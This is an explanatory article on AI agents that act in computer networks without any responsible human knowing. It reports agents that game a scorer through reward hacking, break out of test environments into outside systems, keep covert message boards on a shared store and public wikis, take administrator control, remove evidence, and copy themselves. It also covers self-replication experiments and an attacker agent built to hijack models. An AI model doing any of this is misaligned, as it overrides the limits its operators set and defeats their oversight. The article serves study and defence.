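# AI agents that operate in computer networks without human knowledge

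## What it means for an AI agent to run in a network without human knowledge

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions with software tools to complete a task. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, search the web, maintain computers and deal with customers. An agent can keep working for hours or days after the person who started it has turned to something else, which is usually why people want one. But sometimes nobody who could stop an agent knows what it is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September outside researchers reported that other OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for one another on a stranger's wiki. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) described models compromising real systems "sometimes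 before their creators know what happened".

Headlines mostly called these agents "rogue", which implies a motive. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) saw "a lot of risk" in talking about AI systems that way, since in one of the summer's cases the agents had done what people told them to. The narrower term "unobserved operation" means activity by an agent, whatever its motive, that no responsible human knows about, or recognises for what it is, while it happens.

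"Responsible human" can mean someone at the developer, the operator or the network owner. The developer trained the model. The operator started the agent and should be in charge of it. The network owner owns the computers or website the agent acts on, and may never have heard of the operator. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was the network owner.

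### The loop, and what an agent meets in a network

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in an ordinary program that works in rounds. In each round, the program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and a record of everything so far. The model writes a reply, which may contain a request to open a page or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The rounds continue until the model writes that it has finished, or until the time or money runs out. When a command fails, the model reads the error message in the next round, so its next request may be quite different from the last.

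An agent's transcript is the stored record of its reasoning, actions and results. Even a very complete transcript can miss things. If a command starts a second program that keeps running, the transcript may record only that the program started. An agent's location is also hard to define, because the model may run in a data centre, the loop may run on someone's laptop, and the actions may take effect on a third party's server.

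To an AI agent, a network consists mostly of permissions. Credentials (passwords, keys, digital tokens) let whoever presents them use an account. Shared services, such as file stores, databases and wikis, let one user leave something that another picks up. Each machine also keeps logs of which account connected, when, and what it did. A log entry doesn't normally show whether a person or a model made the request, and an agent that works under an employee's account can look just like the employee. This is a central worry in Schuett's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026), which argues that agents can hold legitimate credentials and improvise with them, and that traditional security controls do not handle this well.

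### Intervention and awareness

When people say that an agent acted "on its own", they tend to conflate the absence of human intervention, where nobody approves the agent's steps, with the absence of human awareness, where nobody knows the agent is acting.

Software agents have long acted without human intervention, and this is mostly harmless. Computer scientists listed "needs no interaction with the user" among the properties of software agents decades before language models existed. It still matters for safety, and in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio ties the danger of losing control to AI systems that can act "without humans in the loop" to check whether the actions are acceptable. But a person who doesn't approve each action may still be watching. The security firm CovertSwarm distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves the destructive or far-reaching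 steps, from a human *on* the loop, who supervises many agents at once, responds to anomalies and can stop any of them. The human on the loop rarely intervenes but knows what the agents are doing much of the time.

A person can also intervene at every step and still have very little idea what the agent is doing, as may happen when someone clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon.

Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in mix concerns about human intervention with concerns about human awareness. A researcher interviewed in *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) was most worried that the system could combine methods of attack and cross from one organisation into another without a human directing each step. That worry is about intervention, and it would stand even if an engineer had watched the entire break-in on a screen. The remark in Axios about creators who did not yet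 know is about awareness, and faster approvals or tighter permissions would not address that concern.

A person may know that an agent exists, where it runs, what it does, or what it is trying to achieve, and can know some of these things without knowing the others. For example, a website's owner can read everything an agent posts but think a human wrote it, and so not know that there is an agent at all. The table shows what each party might know in an ordinary case, where a customer downloads a model, starts an agent with it, and lets it act freely on the web.

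| | That the agent exists | Where it runs | What it does | What it is trying to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | No | No | Knows the model's general tendencies from training, but not the task |
| Operator | Yes | Knows the starting point, perhaps not every machine it has reached | Only if someone reads the transcript | Knows the task, perhaps not what the agent is really pursuing |
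| Network owner | Sees a visitor or an account, perhaps not an agent | Sees only its own machines | Sees the effects on those machines | No |

Nobody in the table is negligent, and no single party has all the information. Even their combined knowledge might be incomplete, because the last column may be empty in every row.

### Why the aim can be missing

An operator can write an agent's task without knowing the agent's aim because of how developers train and test agents. They do much of this in isolated test environments, or sandboxes, where an agent can run commands or attack practice targets without affecting anything outside. A program called the scorer then checks whether the agent has passed. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make whatever led to a pass more likely.

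A scorer measures a stand-in for what a task's designers want, so an agent can earn a high score in a way they did not intend. This is called reward hacking. For example, a scorer might test a list-sorting program on twenty lists. An agent that finds those lists can get full marks with a program that only prints the twenty right answers and cannot sort. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, compares this to a navigation system told only to minimise the time to the airport, which might send the car straight through a park. Reward hacking happened on a larger scale in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to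 accept it. OpenAI knew what task it had set, but anyone who inferred the agents' aim from that task would have been wrong.

The obvious place to look for an agent's aim is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The trace is in ordinary language and often contains a plan. It is harder to know how far the trace can be trusted to explain why the agent acted, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

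### Five cases

A nightly backup script copies a company's files to another building at two every morning. Nobody approves or watches the copying, but the administrator who wrote the script knows that it exists, where it runs, what it does and why. This combination of no human intervention and full human awareness is ordinary. If the administrator leaves and everyone forgets the script, it runs without human knowledge. It still isn't an AI agent, because it contains no model, and anyone who finds it can recover the lost knowledge by reading its few lines.

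On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. One administrator who fought it counted two thousand infected machines within fifteen hours. The worm could check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he had it install itself anyway 14 percent of the time. A machine that the worm reached fifty more times would pick up about seven extra copies (0.14 × 50), each using processor time. Network owners did not know about the worm for some hours, until their computers slowed to a crawl. Morris knew what he had written, but not where the worm was or what it was doing there. He said he meant no damage, but was convicted. The worm falls outside the definition only because it had no AI model in it.

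Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent a list of bugs at six in the evening and reads the results at nine the next morning. No human sees any of the agent's steps during those fifteen hours, but the bug-fixing still counts as observed because the engineer knows that the agent is working, on which machine and on what. If at three in the morning the agent opens an account with an outside service because one of the fixes seemed to need it, that is an out-of-scope action, meaning one outside what the agent's task and permissions allow. Nobody knows about it, so this activity is unobserved. The definition therefore has to apply to activities, because the question of whether an agent as a whole is unobserved will often have no clear answer.

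An agent can run without human knowledge even when its actions are logged, if nobody reads the logs. After OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 of its own past test runs. According to Sophos, a security company, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had compromised the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April 2026, so the detection delay (the time between the start of an unauthorised activity and its recognition by someone able to stop it) was at least eleven weeks. This meets the definition of unobserved operation even though the activity was fully recorded. An operator can shorten the delay by putting more effort into reading the logs, provided they are accurate, but in one set of British government tests that Fortune describes, agents removed evidence of what they had done.

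OpenAI's agents collectively spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a message board, according to the independent researchers whose findings Fortune (2026) reported. Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes thousands of messages exchanged by agents that were supposed to be doing a test of web research. Anybody with a browser could have read the messages, but nobody who came across them and could have stopped the agents understood what they were. Volunteers later searched for more such sites and found likely traces on at least fourteen, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that, for most of the newly found sites, the volunteers could read the posts but could not tell who had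 been running the agents.

### What is old and what is new

Software that copies itself or spreads through networks unnoticed is not new. Programs have travelled through networks unattended since 1971, when Bob Thomas, at the American research firm BBN, wrote Creeper. It moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and a later version copied itself. Creeper was hardly a secret. The machines' operators were collaborators in the project, no more than 28 machines could have run it, and it printed "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can" on arrival. Programs that spread unseen came later, and the Morris worm made them notorious.

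The Morris worm could enter a machine only in the ways its author had written down in advance. Once administrators closed those holes, it could no longer spread, and programmers who had taken apart one copy understood every other copy. An AI agent has no such fixed list, so when an attempt is blocked, the model reads the error message and may then try something nobody has written down. In the July tests, Scientific American reports, an agent found a route out of its test environment that OpenAI had not expected. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, an expert warns against interpreting this as a wish to escape ("capability is not the same thing as intent"), but he thinks security professionals should take the long chain of steps across several systems seriously.

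Attackers have always changed tactics when blocked, but the adapting was done by a person who knew what was going on. Adaptation without such a person seems new. Taking the loop apart, as programmers once took the worm apart, reveals very little, because the program around the model may be a few hundred lines long and doesn't contain the behaviour.

The old precautions are still useful. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) hold that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but deny that thirty-year-old security practice will be enough as agents improve. Both claims are consistent with the contrast drawn here, because a precaution can also stop an agent that improvises, provided it is properly enforced and the agent has no way around it.

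### Four types of rogue activity

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) sorts incidents by what the agent does to the boundaries around it. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. He compares it to viruses and phishing, which already cost the world enormous sums and which defenders mostly contain. Breaking out is leaving the confines its operator set. Full escape goes further, because the agent keeps running somewhere its operator can't reach. One way to do this would be self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Insider infiltration is harm from a position of trust. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, describes this as "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals".

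Sourbut thinks breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The first claim is hard to dispute. The second depends on what counts as an insider. Schuett writes in his headline that agents have *become* an insider-risk problem, and he is right if an insider is anything that holds valid credentials and strays from its task. It is much harder for an AI system to gain an organisation's trust and then use that trust against it, and neither the Hugging Face attack nor the wiki messages are an example of this.

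Incidents can also be classified by cause. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) does this, separating an agent that exploited weaknesses in its containment from a test that people had set up wrongly. It counts three of its four stories as infrastructure failures; the fourth was a controlled study. This scheme is probably more useful to someone who has to fix something.

Neither scheme sorts agents by who knew about them, and each type leaves different people unaware of different things. After a break-in, the network owner may not know that an agent is there. After a breakout, the operator knows that the agent exists but is wrong about where it is, and a full escape could leave that error uncorrected indefinitely. With an infiltrator, everyone would know that the system existed and where it ran, and would be mistaken only about its aim. The wiki agents went unnoticed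 for weeks, but they don't fit neatly into any of these types. Their operator had authorised them to use the web (Fortune, 2026), so they had no sandbox to break out of, and DseWiki let the public edit its pages, so calling what they did there a break-in is a stretch.

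## How an agent comes to run without anyone knowing

An agent's activity can go unnoticed in four fairly ordinary ways. Its operator may know it is running but never check what it does. An employee may connect it to an organisation's systems without telling anyone. It may keep running after its operator thinks it has stopped. Or it may come from outside, either planted by an attacker or created when another agent copied itself onto the network.

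Researchers have measured self-copying by agents in laboratories many times, and security companies have caught planted agents while they were operating. Agents that employees connect and then forget are probably far more common, but there are hardly any figures on them.

### Known agents whose work nobody reads

An operator may well read everything their first agent does, but this soon becomes impossible. Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds, and a person needs thirty seconds to read and understand each one. In an eight-hour day the agent takes 2,880 actions, which would take twenty-four hours to read. Reading the actions of five agents would take 120 hours. So the operator starts reading only the agents' summaries, or only the actions an automatic filter picks out, and never sees the rest.

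*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how "oversight saturation" weakens human review. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. After repeated requests for approval, they begin to approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to spot mistakes.

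Saturation can also set in long before reviewers miss a failure. While nothing goes wrong, an office that has stopped reading its agents' logs looks the same as one that still reads them, so a clean record is poor evidence that anyone is watching. As one test, Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the agents' outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch on an ordinary working day.

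Logs are harder to review when several agents share a job. One might plan a change to a website, another write the code and a third install it. Each log can be clear and each step reasonable by itself, but no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer could read all of one agent's log and still miss what the group was doing.

In all these cases the operator knows that the agent exists, where it started and what its task is, but not what it is doing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face belong here, because OpenAI had started them itself. This is usually the easiest kind of ignorance in this section to correct afterwards, since the operator knows which agent to investigate and often has a transcript.

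Reading everything would not prevent every accident, though. Reid and colleagues mention an incident in which Meta's alignment director (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) watched her own agent delete all her emails, and watching was not enough to stop it.

### Agents that employees connect themselves

A sales manager who wants help with her email might sign up for an agent service and click "allow" when prompted for access to her mailbox, her calendar and the team's shared files. The company's systems then issue a token that lets the agent back in without a password. The next month she wants the agent to update customer records as well, so she clicks "allow" again. When she loses interest in the agent, she closes the window, but the token still works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

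This story involves no attack, and the manager may not have broken any rule she knew of. She is the agent's operator and knows that it exists, but her employer, which owns the network and is responsible for the customer records, does not. The employer's logs show only activity from her account at odd hours. If she leaves the company, no one there will know about the agent. The IT department will normally close her account, which cuts off an agent that depended on it, but an agent that used a shared account or a separate key can keep running.

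Permissions tend to pile up because nothing fails when an agent keeps access it no longer needs, so nobody checks. Missing access gets fixed because it makes a task fail. According to the security company Darktrace, the American and British cybersecurity agencies and their partners warned in 2026 guidance that agents accumulate privileges.

An agent may also be able to do more than its own permissions allow. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks permission for an action can pass the request to another agent that has it. The second agent is likely to treat the request as legitimate, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An unregistered agent with very little access could therefore do a good deal through registered agents, and the logs would attribute the actions to those agents.

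Setting up a personal agent has become easy. OpenClaw, a free program for running one, came out in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. People have used it to check in to flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage their personal accounts. Microsoft has built a product called Scout on the same technology and sells it with administrative controls for organisations, presumably to employers who want their staff to have such agents and want to keep track of them.

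Unregistered agents inside organisations are very hard to count. An organisation can count only the ones it has found, so any count is a lower limit. Public databases of AI incidents don't help much, because they record harms that have already become public. Reid and colleagues think concern for reputation keeps most internal failures out of them.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from outside the workplace, on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. When security researchers tried to find out who was behind its more than 1.5 million agents, they could establish only about 17,000 people, or one for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues take this as some evidence that agents' identities on the site were fabricated, but it might also mean that some people openly run hundreds of agents. Either way, a system's operator can know exactly how many accounts it has and still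 have little idea how many people are behind them.

An inventory of agents, each with its own identity, is the obvious remedy, but it requires someone to issue the identities. Companies that sell agents can issue them for their own products. A person who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer, and nobody can make them look for one.

### Agents that outlast their task or their shutdown

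Some tasks have no natural end. An agent told to "watch this inbox and forward anything urgent" will still be watching a year later if nobody stops it, and by then the person who receives the messages may have changed jobs.

Part of an agent can keep running after its operator stops it. Many agents can start other agents, usually called sub-agents, and give them parts of the work. Each sub-agent is a separate program with its own loop. If an operator shuts down a supervising agent that has started twenty sub-agents, the program keeping track of them is gone, but all twenty keep running unless someone has written the shutdown to pass the signal on. Reid and colleagues describe such sub-agents as running "invisibly and ungoverned". Ordinary software has the same weakness, and programmers are used to finding leftover processes whose parent program ended long ago. Those processes mostly just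 waste memory, but a leftover agent still has a task and credentials.

Unlike an operator who knows there are logs but never reads them, one who thinks they have shut an agent down believes there is nothing left to check, and the records also list the agent as shut down. If someone else owns the network, that owner sees the same account doing the same things as before and has no reason to ask about it.

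When sub-agents use a commercial model, each call adds to a bill, so they may go unnoticed only until someone reads the bill carefully. If the model runs on the organisation's own computers, there is no such bill, and the only sign may be a machine that is busier than expected.

Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping a supervising agent also stop every agent below it, that agents expire automatically, and that platforms cap how many can run at once. Expiry is the most useful of these when nobody knows an agent is running, because it works even if everyone has forgotten the agent. With a 24-hour limit, an orphaned sub-agent runs for a day at most. But operators who want agents to run for weeks will have to renew them, and busy operators will automate the renewal, which could keep a forgotten agent running.

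The framework also covers a more alarming version, called rogue replication, in which an agent gains the ability to copy itself, finds computers to run on and avoids being shut down. Copies that the organisation believes it has retired then persist as "a shadow population". They use up resources and take actions that others can still trace to the organisation, although no one there is overseeing them.

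Reid and colleagues treat a shadow population as the problem of leftover sub-agents on a larger scale, which is only partly right. A leftover sub-agent requires only a gap in a shutdown program, and even a very simple agent could leave one behind. A shadow population requires an agent that can get onto other machines and set itself up there, and a better shutdown program would not be enough to stop it. Reid and colleagues accept that shadow populations are at the edge of what the organisation deploying an agent can deal with. They present both problems as possibilities and cite no documented cases of either.

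### Agents that attackers plant

Planted agents, by contrast, have been found in the wild for some time, mostly in honeypots, which are decoy computers set up only to attract attackers and record what they do. In an early trial reported in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts over about three months. Eight of them, roughly one in a million, might have come from AI agents.

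More recent decoys have imitated AI services and caught attackers who wanted a model to power their tools. The security firm Zenity Labs recorded three operators doing this between March and May 2026. On 12 June another firm, Sysdig, watched an attacker use an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. These numbers can't be compared with the one-in-a-million figure to calculate a growth rate, because a decoy that looks like a free AI model attracts the very people who want one.

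Attackers could easily find a real server to use. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Attackers also target hastily built internal test systems. An employee's experiment that nobody registered or switched off afterward can therefore end up supplying the language model for a stranger's attack.

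The best-documented case became public in October 2026. On 21 October, the security company Symantec published a report by its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar on an agent that hijacks other people's language models and uses them to install cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn digital money for the attacker with the victim's computing power. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) and *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) are both based on that report.

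In the summer of 2026, a tool run by attackers connected to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The tool sent the decoy its complete working instructions, which the attackers expected a real model to carry out. The model was to look for targets, break into them, steal passwords and data, and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. At ten seconds a step, that would take more than eleven days. The attackers had also included material meant to defeat models' safety controls and to hide the mining afterwards.

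In a scheme like this, the owner of the hijacked model pays for its use and may notice only that the machine is slow or the bill is high. The owners of the computers under attack don't know that an agent is there. If anyone can download the model, its developer sees none of this. Even the attackers, who can "hand the model a goal and let it work", in the researchers' words, know only that goal and what the tool sends back.

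The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so Symantec has evidence of the agent's design but not of how many machines, if any, it infected. The 127,000 requests reported in both articles were all the outside traffic the decoy received, and most came from people scanning for exposed models or trying stolen keys. Poireault writes that the researchers found none of the techniques new, but worried that combining them in a single agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

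This agent also doesn't need to copy a model anywhere, because it borrows one. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) as built around an AI agent, which may also borrow its model. The botnet spreads to whatever machines it can reach, and its operators direct it through the messaging service Telegram. In both cases, people started the spreading and want it to continue.

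### Copying on instruction

To copy itself in full, an agent has to move its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its instructions and the program that runs the loop to another machine. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and needs a powerful graphics processor to run. An agent built on one of the main Claude or GPT models reaches the model over the internet and has no access to the weights, so only agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone may download, can copy themselves in full.

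The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. Tests from that period usually covered only part of the self-replication process. In one 2025 test, an agent copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the target machine.

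In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They put an agent on one machine and connected it to a second, which ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. They told the agent to break in and install a working copy of the model and its program. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request from the researchers. In total, they ran more than a thousand experiments. The table gives their results for a single target. Its last column counts refusals as failures and is calculated from their totals.

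| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
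| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's success rate at breaking into a computer and setting up this other developer's model there rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The researchers included the result as a sign of where open-weight models are heading. Developers have released stronger models since.

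Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do once it complies. The last column, which counts refusals, is a closer measure of what an attacker could get from the unmodified model, and by that measure GPT-5.4 looks less than half as dangerous. But an attacker can also rephrase the request and try again, or retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, they used four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. The agent broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the initial instruction. The researchers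 ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

That was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In repeated tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B did much worse. Starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it made a working copy on the next target in 9% of the runs where it did not refuse, and on the one after that in 6%. Combined with the 19% for the first step, these rates imply that about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). The targets were also easy, each with a single simple flaw and no additional defences.

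A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm with a language model inside it. The researchers tested it on a sealed-off network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with weaknesses of the kind found in real company networks. They released the worm fifteen times and let it run for seven days each time. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor.

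On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original. Machines too weak to run the model carried only the rest of the worm and sent queries to infected machines that could run it.

Unlike the Morris worm, which was limited to a fixed list of weaknesses, this one read public warnings during the run and used them to exploit three weaknesses that had become public after its model's training ended. Owners normally have some time to repair their systems between the publication of a warning and the arrival of a worm that exploits the weakness, but a worm that can read the warnings itself shortens that time.

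The worm runs on stolen computing power, so no provider could notice it and cut it off. Switching off one infected machine would not stop the others. Whoever released such a worm would soon lose track of its copies, as Morris did.

Neither experiment shows how long an agent would go unnoticed. Air and colleagues had no defenders in their test environment. Guan and colleagues left out anything that would help the worm hide, to make the published work less useful to criminals. A worm that moves files of many gigabytes between machines and keeps their graphics processors busy for days might be quite conspicuous on a monitored network.

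### Copying without an instruction to copy

In those experiments, people told the agent to copy itself. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a model can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. Their results are only about capability. The evidence on propensity is much weaker, and most of it comes from scenarios in which copying was fairly natural.

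*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes such a scenario. The researchers told an agent that it was a service running on a group of computers, and that its main job was to keep that service available. An automatic process then kept reducing the number of running instances to free up resources. The researchers had instructed the agent to take "appropriate measures" if the number fell, but had not mentioned copying.

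The researchers tested 21 model variants, none newer than May 2025. Eighteen of them started at least one extra instance in at least some runs. They usually added it to the existing group, where the automatic process removed it, and some models repeated this until the run ended. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate group that the process did not affect. Only seven variants did this in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, and the other five in 40% or fewer.

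The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment were instructed to keep a service running, and they did. The paper's talk of agents that "escape" and respond to "existential threats" therefore seems too dramatic. Ordinary server-management software also replaces instances that disappear, and nobody takes this as a sign that it wants to survive. The experiment falls between copying on instruction and copying on the agent's own initiative, probably closer to the former.

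But the result still matters for unobserved operation, because the copies would be equally hard to notice whatever the agent's reason for making them. An administrator who relied on the automatic process to wind the service down would have believed it was gone while a copy kept running under another name. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working copy, checked the original group, found that it was still shrinking, and created another unneeded service. A misunderstanding about when the job was finished could be enough to leave an organisation with agents it doesn't know about.

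In a few results, copying looks less like part of the job. Air and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers had also constructed those situations, and an attempt does not show that a model could succeed. No source discussed here records an agent setting up a full copy of itself outside a test without being asked to or being given a job that called for one.

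Perhaps for this reason, developers now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI has also moved it to a category for further research, so it no longer delays a model's release. These changes are easier to defend if the worry is a model that copies itself without being told to. But attackers will tell a model to copy itself, and they will probably use an open-weight model that neither company's policy covers.

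## Unnoticed inside the operator's own network: OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI started the agents that broke into Hugging Face, ran them on its own computers and stored most of what they wrote. But it did not work out that its agents were responsible until 20 July 2026, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. In the two months before that, an internal team, a monitoring tool and the staff on call had each detected part of the agents' activity, but nobody with the authority to stop the agents had combined these findings.

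Almost all the public evidence about what the staff knew comes from OpenAI, which gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a technical report on 26 August. The company had reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also examined the agents' messages and transcripts. Greenblatt explains that they had agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or its own investigation, so their findings are good evidence about the agents but not about the staff.

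### A note in a shared store

OpenAI trains and tests many agents at once, each in its own isolated environment. The agents often have to install ordinary software, which they would normally download from the internet. OpenAI instead ran a store of software packages inside its research network, using a program called Artifactory, and gave the agents a shared login to it. Many of the agents had no direct internet access, and agents on separate tasks were not supposed to be in contact, but they could all reach the store.

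The store did not separate its users, so an agent could see what other agents had fetched. It could also leave files of its own. The earliest such file listed in OpenAI's technical report dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database that staff had forgotten to upload. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

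Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. Over the following weeks, the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that agents running on different models and doing different tests all used it. They could post there with just the login OpenAI had given them. A security tool looking for intruders would have recorded agents with valid credentials putting small files into a file store.

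On 26 May, agents got from the store to the internet for the first time, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents on the internet that should not have been there. OpenAI describes this in one sentence and does not say who was on the team or whom, if anyone, they told. Also on 26 May, other agents in an unrelated run wrote to Hugging Face using account keys they had found exposed online. This was more than six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected.

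The board was still there on 11 June, when OpenAI began training a new research model to be highly persistent. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the new model could benefit from the messages earlier models had left. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack later ran on the new model.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a security test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a practice program through a particular weakness. The responders also worked out that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was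 no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. One may have been that the agents were being tested on hacking, so scanning a network looked like part of the task. The company had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, to measure everything the models could do. The responders could only tell that something was wrong by noticing that the agents were attacking the store, which was not a practice target. They apparently noticed this and still judged that the run could continue.

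The activity went on for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it failed. Responders investigating the failure on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a clean replacement running early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory, and tests resumed on 7 July.

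OpenAI believed at this point that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. It had closed the route the agents had used to become administrators. It soon restarted the same test, with the same impossible tasks, on a model that had trained while the first board was up. Just under 47 hours after the new store came online, agents used it to reach the internet again by another route. A new message board appeared that afternoon, 8 July.

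### Whether OpenAI knew what it was wiping

When OpenAI replaced the store, the agents lost all the messages on the first board. Press accounts disagree about whether anyone at the company realised this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says that researchers dealing with the outage "inadvertently wiped the board without knowing it existed". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, says that OpenAI "discovered its models' messages and shut down the operation in early July". Both accounts come from the same talk at Black Hat.

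The technical report, published three weeks later, doesn't quite match either of them. In it, OpenAI says that a team had seen the board in May and that responders had identified it on 27 June, so at least a few people in the company knew about it well before the wipe. But OpenAI adds that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

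The Axios version can still be true of the people who rebuilt the store, since they may never have heard what the on-call staff had concluded eight days earlier. It is wrong if it means that nobody at OpenAI knew. Forlini's version is harder to defend, because OpenAI could hardly have set out to shut down the board when its incident leaders didn't know about it.

It is unclear whether "not apparent" means that nobody told the leaders about the board, or that somebody told them and they thought little of it. A rule about reporting such things to leaders would fix only the first problem.

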